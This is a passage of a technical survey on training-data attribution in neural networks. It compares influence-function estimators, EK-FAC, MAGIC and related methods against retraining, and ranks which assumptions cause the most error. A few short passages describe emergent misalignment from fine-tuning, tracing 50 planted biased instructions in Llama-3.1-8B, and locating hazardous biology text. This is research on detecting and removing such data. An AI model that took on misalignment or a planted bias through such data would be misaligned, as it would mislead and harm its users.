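The tests covered image classifiers, two small regression tasks and GPT-2, with half the training data left out each time. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all of them. It reached about 0.5 in many settings with one model, and often 0.6 when scores were averaged over several models trained with different random seeds. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, from 0.25 for EK-FAC to 0.6 for averaged ASTRA scores. Some of that gain comes from the averaging, although averaging generally helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC. ResNet-9 is also a hard case for EK-FAC, which makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers. It treats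 derivatives at different positions in an image as uncorrelated and assumes that their statistics are the same at every position.

In another experiment, using networks trained on handwritten digits and clothing images, keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS considerably. The score kept rising as the solver worked through progressively flatter directions, so these contained useful information, at least on these small networks. This counts against the Arnoldi method, which drops the flat directions on the grounds that estimates along them are mostly noise.

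Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured the effect of each approximation separately. They used networks small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. Each setting required about 5,000 retrained models, from 100 groups and 50 random seeds. They moved from the exact Hessian to K-FAC in four steps and recorded how much the LDS fell at each. The table gives each step's share of the total fall for an eight-layer network.

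| Approximation | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignore curvature between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Use K-FAC's directions, with measured curvature (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Replace measured curvature with products (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The Gauss-Newton matrix is least accurate for a model that fits its data poorly, so it makes sense that using it did the most harm after 10 epochs. At that point it caused 3.5% of the numerical error in the curvature but 72% of the lost accuracy. An approximation can therefore be close to the Hessian and still make the scores less accurate.

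Hong and colleagues name K-FAC's factorisation as the main source of degradation. Their measurements of numerical error support this better than the LDS results do, where the most harmful approximation step changes with training. EK-FAC, which measures the curvature along each direction, still gave a higher LDS than K-FAC. It can't correct the directions themselves, which matched the true ones less well in deeper networks.

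The differences in accuracy between all the methods shrank as training converged, so a better curvature estimate helps less when a model fits its data well. The study didn't include convolutional networks or transformers, the architecture behind language models. It also discarded every direction with curvature below 0.0001 instead of using damping, and Hong and colleagues didn't test how much this cut-off affected the results.

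### Spreading exact backward passes over many test points

Another option is to combine several test points in each of MAGIC's backward passes, as Chen and colleagues do. A pass that starts from a weighted sum of the test points' gradients returns the sum of their influence scores with the same weights.

Suppose two test points have true scores of (3, 0, −1) and (1, 2, −1) for three training examples. One pass on the sum of their gradients returns (4, 2, −2). The method then estimates each test point's scores as the closest multiple of this list, which an extra forward pass can find without knowing the true scores. The estimates are (2.33, 1.17, −1.17) and (1.67, 0.83, −0.83). They rank the examples correctly for the first test point, but for the second they put example 1 above example 2. More passes with different weights on the gradients would separate the two test points' scores.

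Chen and colleagues give two rules for choosing the weights. MAGE is designed to keep the total squared error small. It searches for the combinations that account for most of the size of the test gradients, so test points with large gradients dominate. SPELL is designed to make the average LDS high, which counts every test point equally. After a few passes with MAGE's weights, SPELL estimates the size of each test point's scores and divides by it, so that test points with small scores count as much as the others.

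Both rules were tested on 500 CIFAR-10 test images with 1% of the training data removed, and the results were averaged over ten ResNet-9 models. The error is relative to the overall size of the true scores.

| Choice of passes | Error, 50 passes | LDS, 50 passes | Error, 100 passes | LDS, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
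| Random weights | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| One test image per pass | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

With 100 passes, MAGE reproduced the scores with an error of only 16%, but its LDS was slightly lower than that of random weights. A few test images with very large scores can account for most of the squared error, so MAGE can achieve a low error by estimating those scores accurately, even if it ranks the training data badly for the other images.

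Even SPELL reached only half of MAGIC's 0.91, which takes 500 separate passes. A better rule for choosing weights wouldn't help much. Chen and colleagues computed combinations from the full set of true scores, which no one would have in practice, and 100 of these combinations reached 0.52. The test images depend on the training data in ways too different for 100 lists to describe.

One pass per image gives a lower average but exact scores for the chosen images. If those 100 images have an LDS of about 0.91, the other 400 must average about 0.20. Separate passes are therefore better for an engineer who cares about a hundred particular predictions, while SPELL makes more sense when every test point matters equally. SPELL did somewhat better on the language model fine-tuned on stories, with an LDS of 0.39 from 50 passes and 0.55 from 100.

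### Finding, removing and choosing data

An estimator's LDS doesn't determine whether it helps with a practical task. *DATE-LM* (Jiao et al., 2025) tests estimators for language models on three tasks: choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and tracing facts to their sources. No method did best on all three, and simple baselines sometimes matched the estimators.

Quirke and colleagues tested whether MAGIC could find the text that teaches a model about biosecurity. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset of hazardous biology, and scored every token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. MAGIC suits this task because the whole test counts as one query and needs one backward pass. But random removal is an easy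 baseline to beat, and the experiment doesn't show whether EK-FAC or a list of biology terms would have found most of the same tokens.

Some behaviours have no obvious loss to differentiate. One is emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. Bergson handles such cases by generating several answers to a prompt and having another language model grade how strongly each one shows the behaviour. It then uses the gradient that would make the high-graded answers more likely as the test gradient. Quirke and colleagues report that filtering training data this way reduced emergent misalignment at least as much as WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, and sometimes more. Where the two perform equally well, the classifier is easier to use because it needs no gradients from the model, but attribution has more to offer when the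 harmful examples don't look harmful.

Simple estimators can be enough for choosing data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions to improve its summaries of conversations. At each step, they took the inner product of each batch example's gradient with the gradient of one sample summary, then dropped the half of the batch with the lowest values. This method uses no curvature or checkpoints. Perplexity on the summaries, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 6.31 after ordinary training, 5.11 when they selected examples separately for each layer, and 4.87 when they did the same while training only a small adapter.

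Selection increased the time per step from 89 to 146 milliseconds, so a fair comparison should give ordinary training the same total time, or about 64% more steps. That probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because the perplexity of the ordinary run was already drifting upward. Liu and colleagues didn't try two alternatives that need less computation: dropping a random half of each batch, and adding the 16 sample summaries to the training data.

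## Experiments in which an assumption fails

Testing an estimator against retrained models measures its total error but doesn't identify which assumption caused it. Each experiment below is designed to vary one assumption and measure how the scores change. Most use small models, and in ordinary training several assumptions fail at once.

### Convexity and stationarity

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence functions with retraining on networks of increasing size. Their smallest network, an iris classifier with one hidden layer of five units, was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They trained it with and without weight decay, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, as damping does, but also changes the training loss itself, bringing it closer to strict convexity. For the test flower with the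 highest loss, the rank correlation between estimated and measured influence was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

The next experiments used image classifiers. The table gives the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss, computed over the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence.

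| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Accuracy was generally lower for deeper networks. Weight decay raised the correlation for every network on MNIST but lowered it for two of the four on CIFAR-10, so it isn't a reliable fix. A correlation over 40 images has a standard error of about 0.16, and each figure covers a single test image, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

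To save time, Basu and colleagues measured influence by resuming training from the trained parameters with one example left out, for about 6% of the original steps. On ImageNet, the correlations between the estimates and these measurements were below 0.15. But when they resumed training for two more passes with every image included, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. Removing one image out of more than a million would probably change the loss much less, so the low correlations are weak evidence against the estimator.

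Stationarity also matters because an example's influence can change sign during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer linear network to list the features of various animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. Training on the dog lowered the loss on the sparrow during the first stage, since both are animals, but raised it during the second. Retraining without the dog and recording the losses throughout gave a similar pattern. A score from one checkpoint can therefore have the wrong sign for a later one.

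### The proximal Bregman response

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that influence functions are accurate answers to a different question. They divided the gap between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap arises because retraining from the original starting point can reach a different minimum from training that resumes at the trained parameters.
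2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which penalises distance from the trained parameters. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
3. The non-convergence gap appears when training stopped early, because resuming it changes the model even if no example is missing.
4. The linearisation error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line.
5. The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product only approximately.

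They measured each part by removing 20 random training examples one at a time, applying the changes in this order, and recording how far the model's outputs moved. All five parts were small for logistic regression, which is convex. For neural networks, the last two were usually at least ten times smaller than the first three. In a two-layer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

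The question without the first three gaps is the proximal Bregman response. With θ_s for the final parameters and f for the model's output, the response to removing example i is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ D(f(xⱼ; θ), f(xⱼ; θ_s)) − (1/n) L(zᵢ; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖²

The Bregman divergence D measures how far a new output y is from the old output y_s. It equals L(y) − L(y_s) − L′(y_s)(y − y_s), which is the change in loss minus its linear approximation at y_s. For half the squared error, D is ½(y − y_s)², so the model's own predictions replace the training labels. If no example is removed, θ_s is already the minimum, regardless of where training stopped.

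Suppose the training set has a thousand copies each of 1, 2 and 6, and training stops at θ = 2.25 after two steps. An engineer then removes one 6.

| Procedure | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Resume training until it converges | +0.749 |
| Solve the proximal Bregman problem, with λ = 0 | −0.00125 |
| Repeat the original two steps from θ = 0 | −0.00075 |

Resuming training mostly measures the effect of the extra training, and even moves θ in the wrong direction. The proximal Bregman response avoids this, but it still differs from the result of repeating the original run because it leaves out how the 6 affected the path to 2.25. For an additional training number of 2.5, which lies between the stopped value and the mean, the proximal Bregman response and the repeated run would give effects with opposite signs.

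Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with all three quantities on networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. These are the rank correlations for the change in test loss:

| Network | Retraining from the start | Resumed training | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
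| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The reply therefore doesn't help predict the effect of retraining, since the correlations in that column are all close to zero. It is useful for studying how one existing model would change if it fitted an example less well but kept its other predictions. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for finding mislabelled examples, because that task doesn't require exact retraining effects.

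The near-zero correlations probably overstate the failure, though, because each measured effect comes from one retraining run with one example missing, and training noise can be larger than such an effect. EK-FAC's scores were poor but better than chance in most of the previous section's group-removal tests, which measure larger effects. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, also questioned the validation procedures and considered the cause of the fragility still unclear.

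*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses the new target as the reference for the influence of single examples, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it for groups. High agreement in these tests shows that the estimates approximate this target well, but it isn't evidence that they predict the effect of retraining.

### Treating the earlier layers as fixed

Computing influence scores from the last layer alone amounts to treating the network as a linear model on fixed features. Yeh, Taly and colleagues tested this simplification in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), using a small convolutional network that sorts news articles by topic. They computed TracIn scores from one layer at a time, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring training examples, and retrained. The table gives the average change in the model's output for the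 correct topic. Removing helpful examples should lower that output, and removing harmful ones should raise it.

| Layer used for the scores | Helpful examples removed | Harmful examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Examples identified as helpful using the last layer's gradients had about a fifth of the effect of those identified using the first layer's. Removing the examples that the last layer's gradients identified as harmful made predictions worse. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to gradients being more similar in the last layer, where the average cosine similarity between two random articles was 0.23, compared with 0.035 in the first. By the last layer, the network has converted different articles into similar features, so the gradients carry less information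 about which training articles resemble the test article.

Yeh and colleagues concluded that the first layer of a language model, which converts words into numbers, is the best place to measure influence. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute this. They added noise to the training data for eight language tasks, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores and retrained, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and 10 random seeds. The middle attention layers gave better scores than the first layers. Yeh and colleagues had chosen a layer using cancellation, which compares the total size of the gradients with how far the weights moved. Vitel and Chhabra found this measure unreliable.

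Last-layer scores remain doubtful despite the disagreement over the best layer. Feldman and Zhang's last-layer retraining missed almost all of the memorised images, which is more direct evidence that fixing the earlier layers can hide most of an example's effect.

### Using an SGD formula for AdamW

The optimiser assumption has the cleanest test, because the training run and the measured influences can stay the same while only the formula changes. Deng and colleagues trained four models with AdamW and compared SGD-influence with a version that follows AdamW's own rule. Apart from a correction to the averages early in training, AdamW updates each parameter like this:

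m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηm / (√v + ε)

Here g is the batch gradient, m and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and ε is a small constant. Under plain SGD, removing an example shifts θ in one step by η times that example's share of the batch gradient. AdamW spreads the shift over multiple steps through m, and the size of the shift depends on v.

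Suppose η is 0.001 and an example contributes 0.01 to the batch gradient of each of two parameters. The SGD formula predicts a shift of 0.00001 in both. If √v is 1 for the first parameter and 0.01 for the second, AdamW eventually shifts the first by about 0.00001 and the second by about 0.001, ignoring curvature and the small change in v. The SGD prediction is correct for the first parameter but a hundred times too small for the second, so it can rank training examples in the wrong order.

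AdamW-influence corrects this by removing the example from the gradient instead of directly shifting the parameters. It then tracks the resulting small changes in all three quantities, written dm, dv and dθ:

dm ← β₁dm + (1 − β₁)dg

dv ← β₂dv + 2(1 − β₂)g dg

dθ ← (1 − ηλ)dθ − η[dm / (√v + ε) − m dv / (2√v(√v + ε)²)]

At the step where the example is missing, dg is the negative of that example's share of the batch gradient. At later steps, dg is H dθ, because the gradient changes when the parameters do. The expression in square brackets is the derivative of m / (√v + ε). Running the calculation backward scores every example in one sweep through the run, so the runtime is still proportional to T.

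Deng and colleagues measured the rank correlation with TSLOO at several learning rates. The table shows the highest and lowest rate for each model.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
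| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Correcting the optimiser nearly doubled the correlation for GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but the scores for the MNIST models at 0.001 remained close to useless. The main error in the MNIST case comes from approximating a curved path with straight lines. A higher learning rate makes each step longer, which increases this error, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run. AdamW-influence ranked the batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested for examples used in the last few steps, but did much worse for examples used early on.

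An engineer can estimate this error without retraining. Deng and colleagues derive an approximate error for each step and parameter:

η[‖dθ‖² / √v + (H dθ)² / v]

They carry these errors forward to the end of the run and add them up. The totals had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors on the MNIST models. Computing them took one additional Hessian-vector product per step.

The error also limits how far ahead it is useful to look when choosing data during training, because a longer horizon includes more error as well as more of an example's effect. Deng and colleagues scored candidate examples by their predicted effect K steps later. On the fully connected network, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

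### Smoothness over a long run

MAGIC differentiates the optimiser exactly, so the mismatch above doesn't affect it, but it needs smooth training. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tried it on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Their 86-million-parameter model trained for 30,518 steps. As MAGIC worked backwards through them, its running derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, the derivative would grow by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, while 32-bit floating-point numbers go up to about 10³⁸. Of the resulting scores, 44.7% weren't finite numbers.

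Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the derivative during the backward pass. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. With 12 retrained models per run, neither result differs reliably from zero. Limiting the derivative also makes it inexact, so the method loses its main advantage.

Another option is to smooth the training itself by adding a larger constant under AdamW's square root. The table shows how different recipes affected learning, measured on 200 arithmetic problems the model hadn't seen.

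| Training recipe | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AdamW | 189 |
| Muon, a different optimiser | 194 |
| AdamW with a limit on gradient size | 193 |
| AdamW with a constant of 0.0001 or 0.01 | 0 |

The larger constants stopped the model from learning arithmetic, so there was no skill to attribute. Without a constant, the scores weren't finite even for short stretches of training. A constant of 10⁻⁶ worked for short stretches, with an LDS of 0.96. No setting in the sweep both let the model learn arithmetic and gave stable scores for the full run.

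MAGIC did much better when Lee and colleagues applied it only to a short stretch of training from a checkpoint. On the smaller model, its LDS was 0.90 to 0.99 over 25 steps with 512 text blocks per step. With 256 blocks per step, it was 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. They often kept the amount of data fixed, so smaller batches also meant more steps, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of batch size and step count. On a 152-million-parameter model, the median LDS was at least 0.86 in four stretches of 100 steps with 512 blocks per step, so MAGIC's accuracy isn't generally limited to stretches shorter than 100 steps.

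Lee and colleagues tried a simpler estimator, which compared gradients at the checkpoint where each of six stretches of training began, but it did not solve the problem. Its linear datamodeling score (LDS) ranged from −0.08 to 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same retrained models.

These results qualify MAGIC's near-perfect scores in the previous section, which came from fine-tuning and from small image classifiers. An exact derivative can be accurate in those settings and still fail over tens of thousands of pretraining steps.

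### Using one run to represent others

Scores that are accurate for one training run may not apply to another. Lee and colleagues scored the same text blocks in runs that differed in batch size, optimiser or the constant under the square root. Correlations between the runs' block rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, and changing the random seed gave similar results. Ilyas and Engstrom describe predicting one particular model's behaviour as technically harder than the standard problem, since a perfect method has to reproduce it exactly. But an engineer who plans to delete data and train a new model needs scores that remain useful in a different run.

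Broader patterns were more stable. In several runs, worked arithmetic examples and single arithmetic facts were at least about twice as common in both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. Lee and colleagues also deleted one type of text at a time from the larger model's further training. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with an average of 148 after random deletion. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so part of this effect may come from the format rather than the arithmetic.

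The order of the training data alone can change an influence score. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the first two images of the digit 1 between runs. The first image got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all selected noticeably different images as influential when the random seed changed.

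Averaging over runs removes some of this noise, but researchers must still choose what to measure. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The two removals have the same average effect. An engineer who will retrain once should prefer to remove the first example, while one who will train many models and keep the best should prefer to remove the second.

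f-INE treats influence as a test of whether someone could tell that an example was missing. Throughout one training run, it records how closely the test gradient matches the gradients of batches with the example and of batches without it. It then looks for a threshold that separates the two sets of values. If the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of α and a miss rate of β, the score is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

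Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The score is 0 when both error rates are 50% and about 2 when both are 16%. f-INE uses the threshold that gives the largest score.

Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a set of instructions that included 50 with a hidden bias against Joe Biden. They compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages the cosine similarity of gradients over checkpoints. Across three seeds, f-INE's scores varied 64% less than LESS's, relative to their average size. The 20% of examples that f-INE ranked highest contained more than 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS.

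Greater stability doesn't prove greater accuracy, since an estimator that always returned the same wrong ranking would be perfectly stable. The biased instructions give some evidence that f-INE is also more accurate, but on mislabelled digits it was only 0.05% better than TracIn. f-INE also uses variation within a run to stand in for variation between runs. Panda and colleagues subtract the results of a second model to reduce the dependence between steps, but they didn't compare f-INE's scores with the effects of retraining.

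### Gradient size

Most gradient-based scores assume that a larger inner product means a more relevant training example. Yeh and colleagues show why this can fail. By the chain rule, such a score is a product of three factors:

loss factor of the training example × similarity × loss factor of the test point

A loss factor measures how much the loss changes with the model's output. For a yes-or-no classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the predicted probability minus the label. If the model gives a training example's label a probability of 0.99, the factor's size is 0.01. If the example is mislabelled and its label gets a probability of 0.01, the size is 0.99.

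Suppose the well-fitted example has a similarity of 1 to the test point and the mislabelled one a similarity of 0.02. Before multiplying by the test point's own factor, their scores are 0.01 and 0.0198 in magnitude, so the nearly unrelated mislabelled example ranks higher. Its loss factor multiplies its score for every test point, so a few high-loss examples can appear near the top of every ranking.

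A few parameters can dominate in the same way. In the news classifier, 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the word layer were biases, constants added to a unit's input. Over all the training examples, the total size of the gradients for these biases was larger than that for all the other weights. But the biases changed much less during training because gradients from different examples cancelled. When the biases were left out of TracIn, the effect of removing helpful examples went from −0.036 to −0.065, and the effect of removing harmful examples went from 0.011 to 0.046.

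Cosine similarity corrects for size by dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients. Vitel and Chhabra propose two other corrections. One ranks the training examples separately for each layer and validation example, then adds up the ranks. The other turns the ranks into votes and counts only the lowest-scoring examples, to find data worth removing. Both often led to better retrained models than averaging the raw scores.

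A high-loss example can move the parameters further, so a score normalised in this way no longer estimates the change in test loss. An engineer looking for mislabelled data may want to keep the gradient size, because a large loss is often the sign of a wrong label. Normalising makes more sense for finding training examples that resemble a particular test case.

### Adding up scores for groups

Engineers usually remove or select examples in groups, and most estimators score a group by adding up its members' scores. On a training set of a thousand copies each of 1, 2 and 6, influence functions estimate that removing one 6 lowers the test loss by 0.001. Adding up the estimates for all thousand 6s gives a fall of 1, which is more than the initial test loss of 0.5. Removing them all actually lowers the loss by 0.375.

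Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct part of this error by keeping the curvature of the test loss. If δ is the sum of the parameter shifts that influence functions predict for a group, the estimated change in test loss is

g_test · δ + ½ δᵀH_test δ

where H_test is the Hessian of the test loss. The first term is the usual sum. For the thousand 6s, δ is −1, so the second term adds 0.5 and the estimated fall becomes 0.5. The remaining error comes from δ itself, since the true shift is −1.5.

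Expanding the second term gives one contribution for each pair of examples in the group. For a classifier, two similar examples are largely redundant if they have the same label, but complement each other if their labels differ, because together they help locate the decision boundary.

Heo and colleagues compared both estimates with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9. The interaction term improved the rank correlation in all six, by up to 0.67. They chose groups of similar examples, the hardest case for a sum. A typical LDS test uses random groups, where the interactions should matter less. However, MAGIC's accuracy also fell on random groups when more data was removed.

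The error has practical consequences. Heo and colleagues selected 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven tasks.

| Selection method | Average score on seven tasks | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest influence-function scores | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| LESS | 61.2 | 41.8 |
| Influence functions with interactions | 66.9 | 52.7 |

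Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores was worse than choosing at random, probably because many of them were redundant. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, almost all the examples chosen this way came from a few digits. LESS, which normalises gradient size, did better on average but was still worse than random selection.

The interaction-aware method picks one example at a time and lowers the scores of candidates that overlap with those already chosen. For this pool, that takes about 3.7 billion inner products per task. The method did not score highest on every task. On grade-school maths, the simpler method of choosing texts with similar internal features did better, scoring 58.4.

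### Ranking the assumptions by measured harm

The studies use different models and tests, so they support only a rough ranking. The table orders the assumptions by how far accuracy fell where each one failed most severely.

| Assumption | Comparison | Smaller violation | Larger violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convexity and stationarity | Proximal Bregman response, then retraining from the start | 0.52 to 0.99 | −0.08 to 0.12 |
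| One run represents others | LDS within a run, then agreement between runs | Up to 0.99 | 0.09 or less |
| Smooth training | MAGIC over 25 steps, then a full run with limited derivatives | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Additivity | Interaction-aware scores, then sums, for similar groups | – | Up to 0.67 lower |
| SGD optimiser | AdamW-influence, then SGD-influence | 0.09 to 0.84 | 0.02 to 0.72 |

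The top row probably exaggerates the harm from failures of convexity and stationarity, because noise in single retraining runs also lowers the correlation. In Basu and colleagues' iris experiment, which avoided most of this noise, removing weight decay lowered the correlation by 0.46. The next two rows come from the same small arithmetic models. The difference between runs matters only if the engineer wants to apply the scores to a new run.

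Additivity could rank from near the top to near the bottom, depending on how similar the examples in a group are. The optimiser's rank is more certain, because Deng and colleagues changed only the formula. In their experiments, using the SGD formula lowered the correlation by 0.05 to 0.39.

There are no comparable correlations for last-layer scores or gradient size. Feldman and Zhang's result suggests that ignoring the earlier layers is among the most harmful failures, at least for image classifiers. The harm from gradient size is harder to rank because no experiment here changed only the normalisation and then compared the scores with retraining.

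Correcting one failure doesn't help much if a larger one remains. For the convolutional network at a learning rate of 0.001, using the right optimiser formula increased the correlation only from 0.015 to 0.090.
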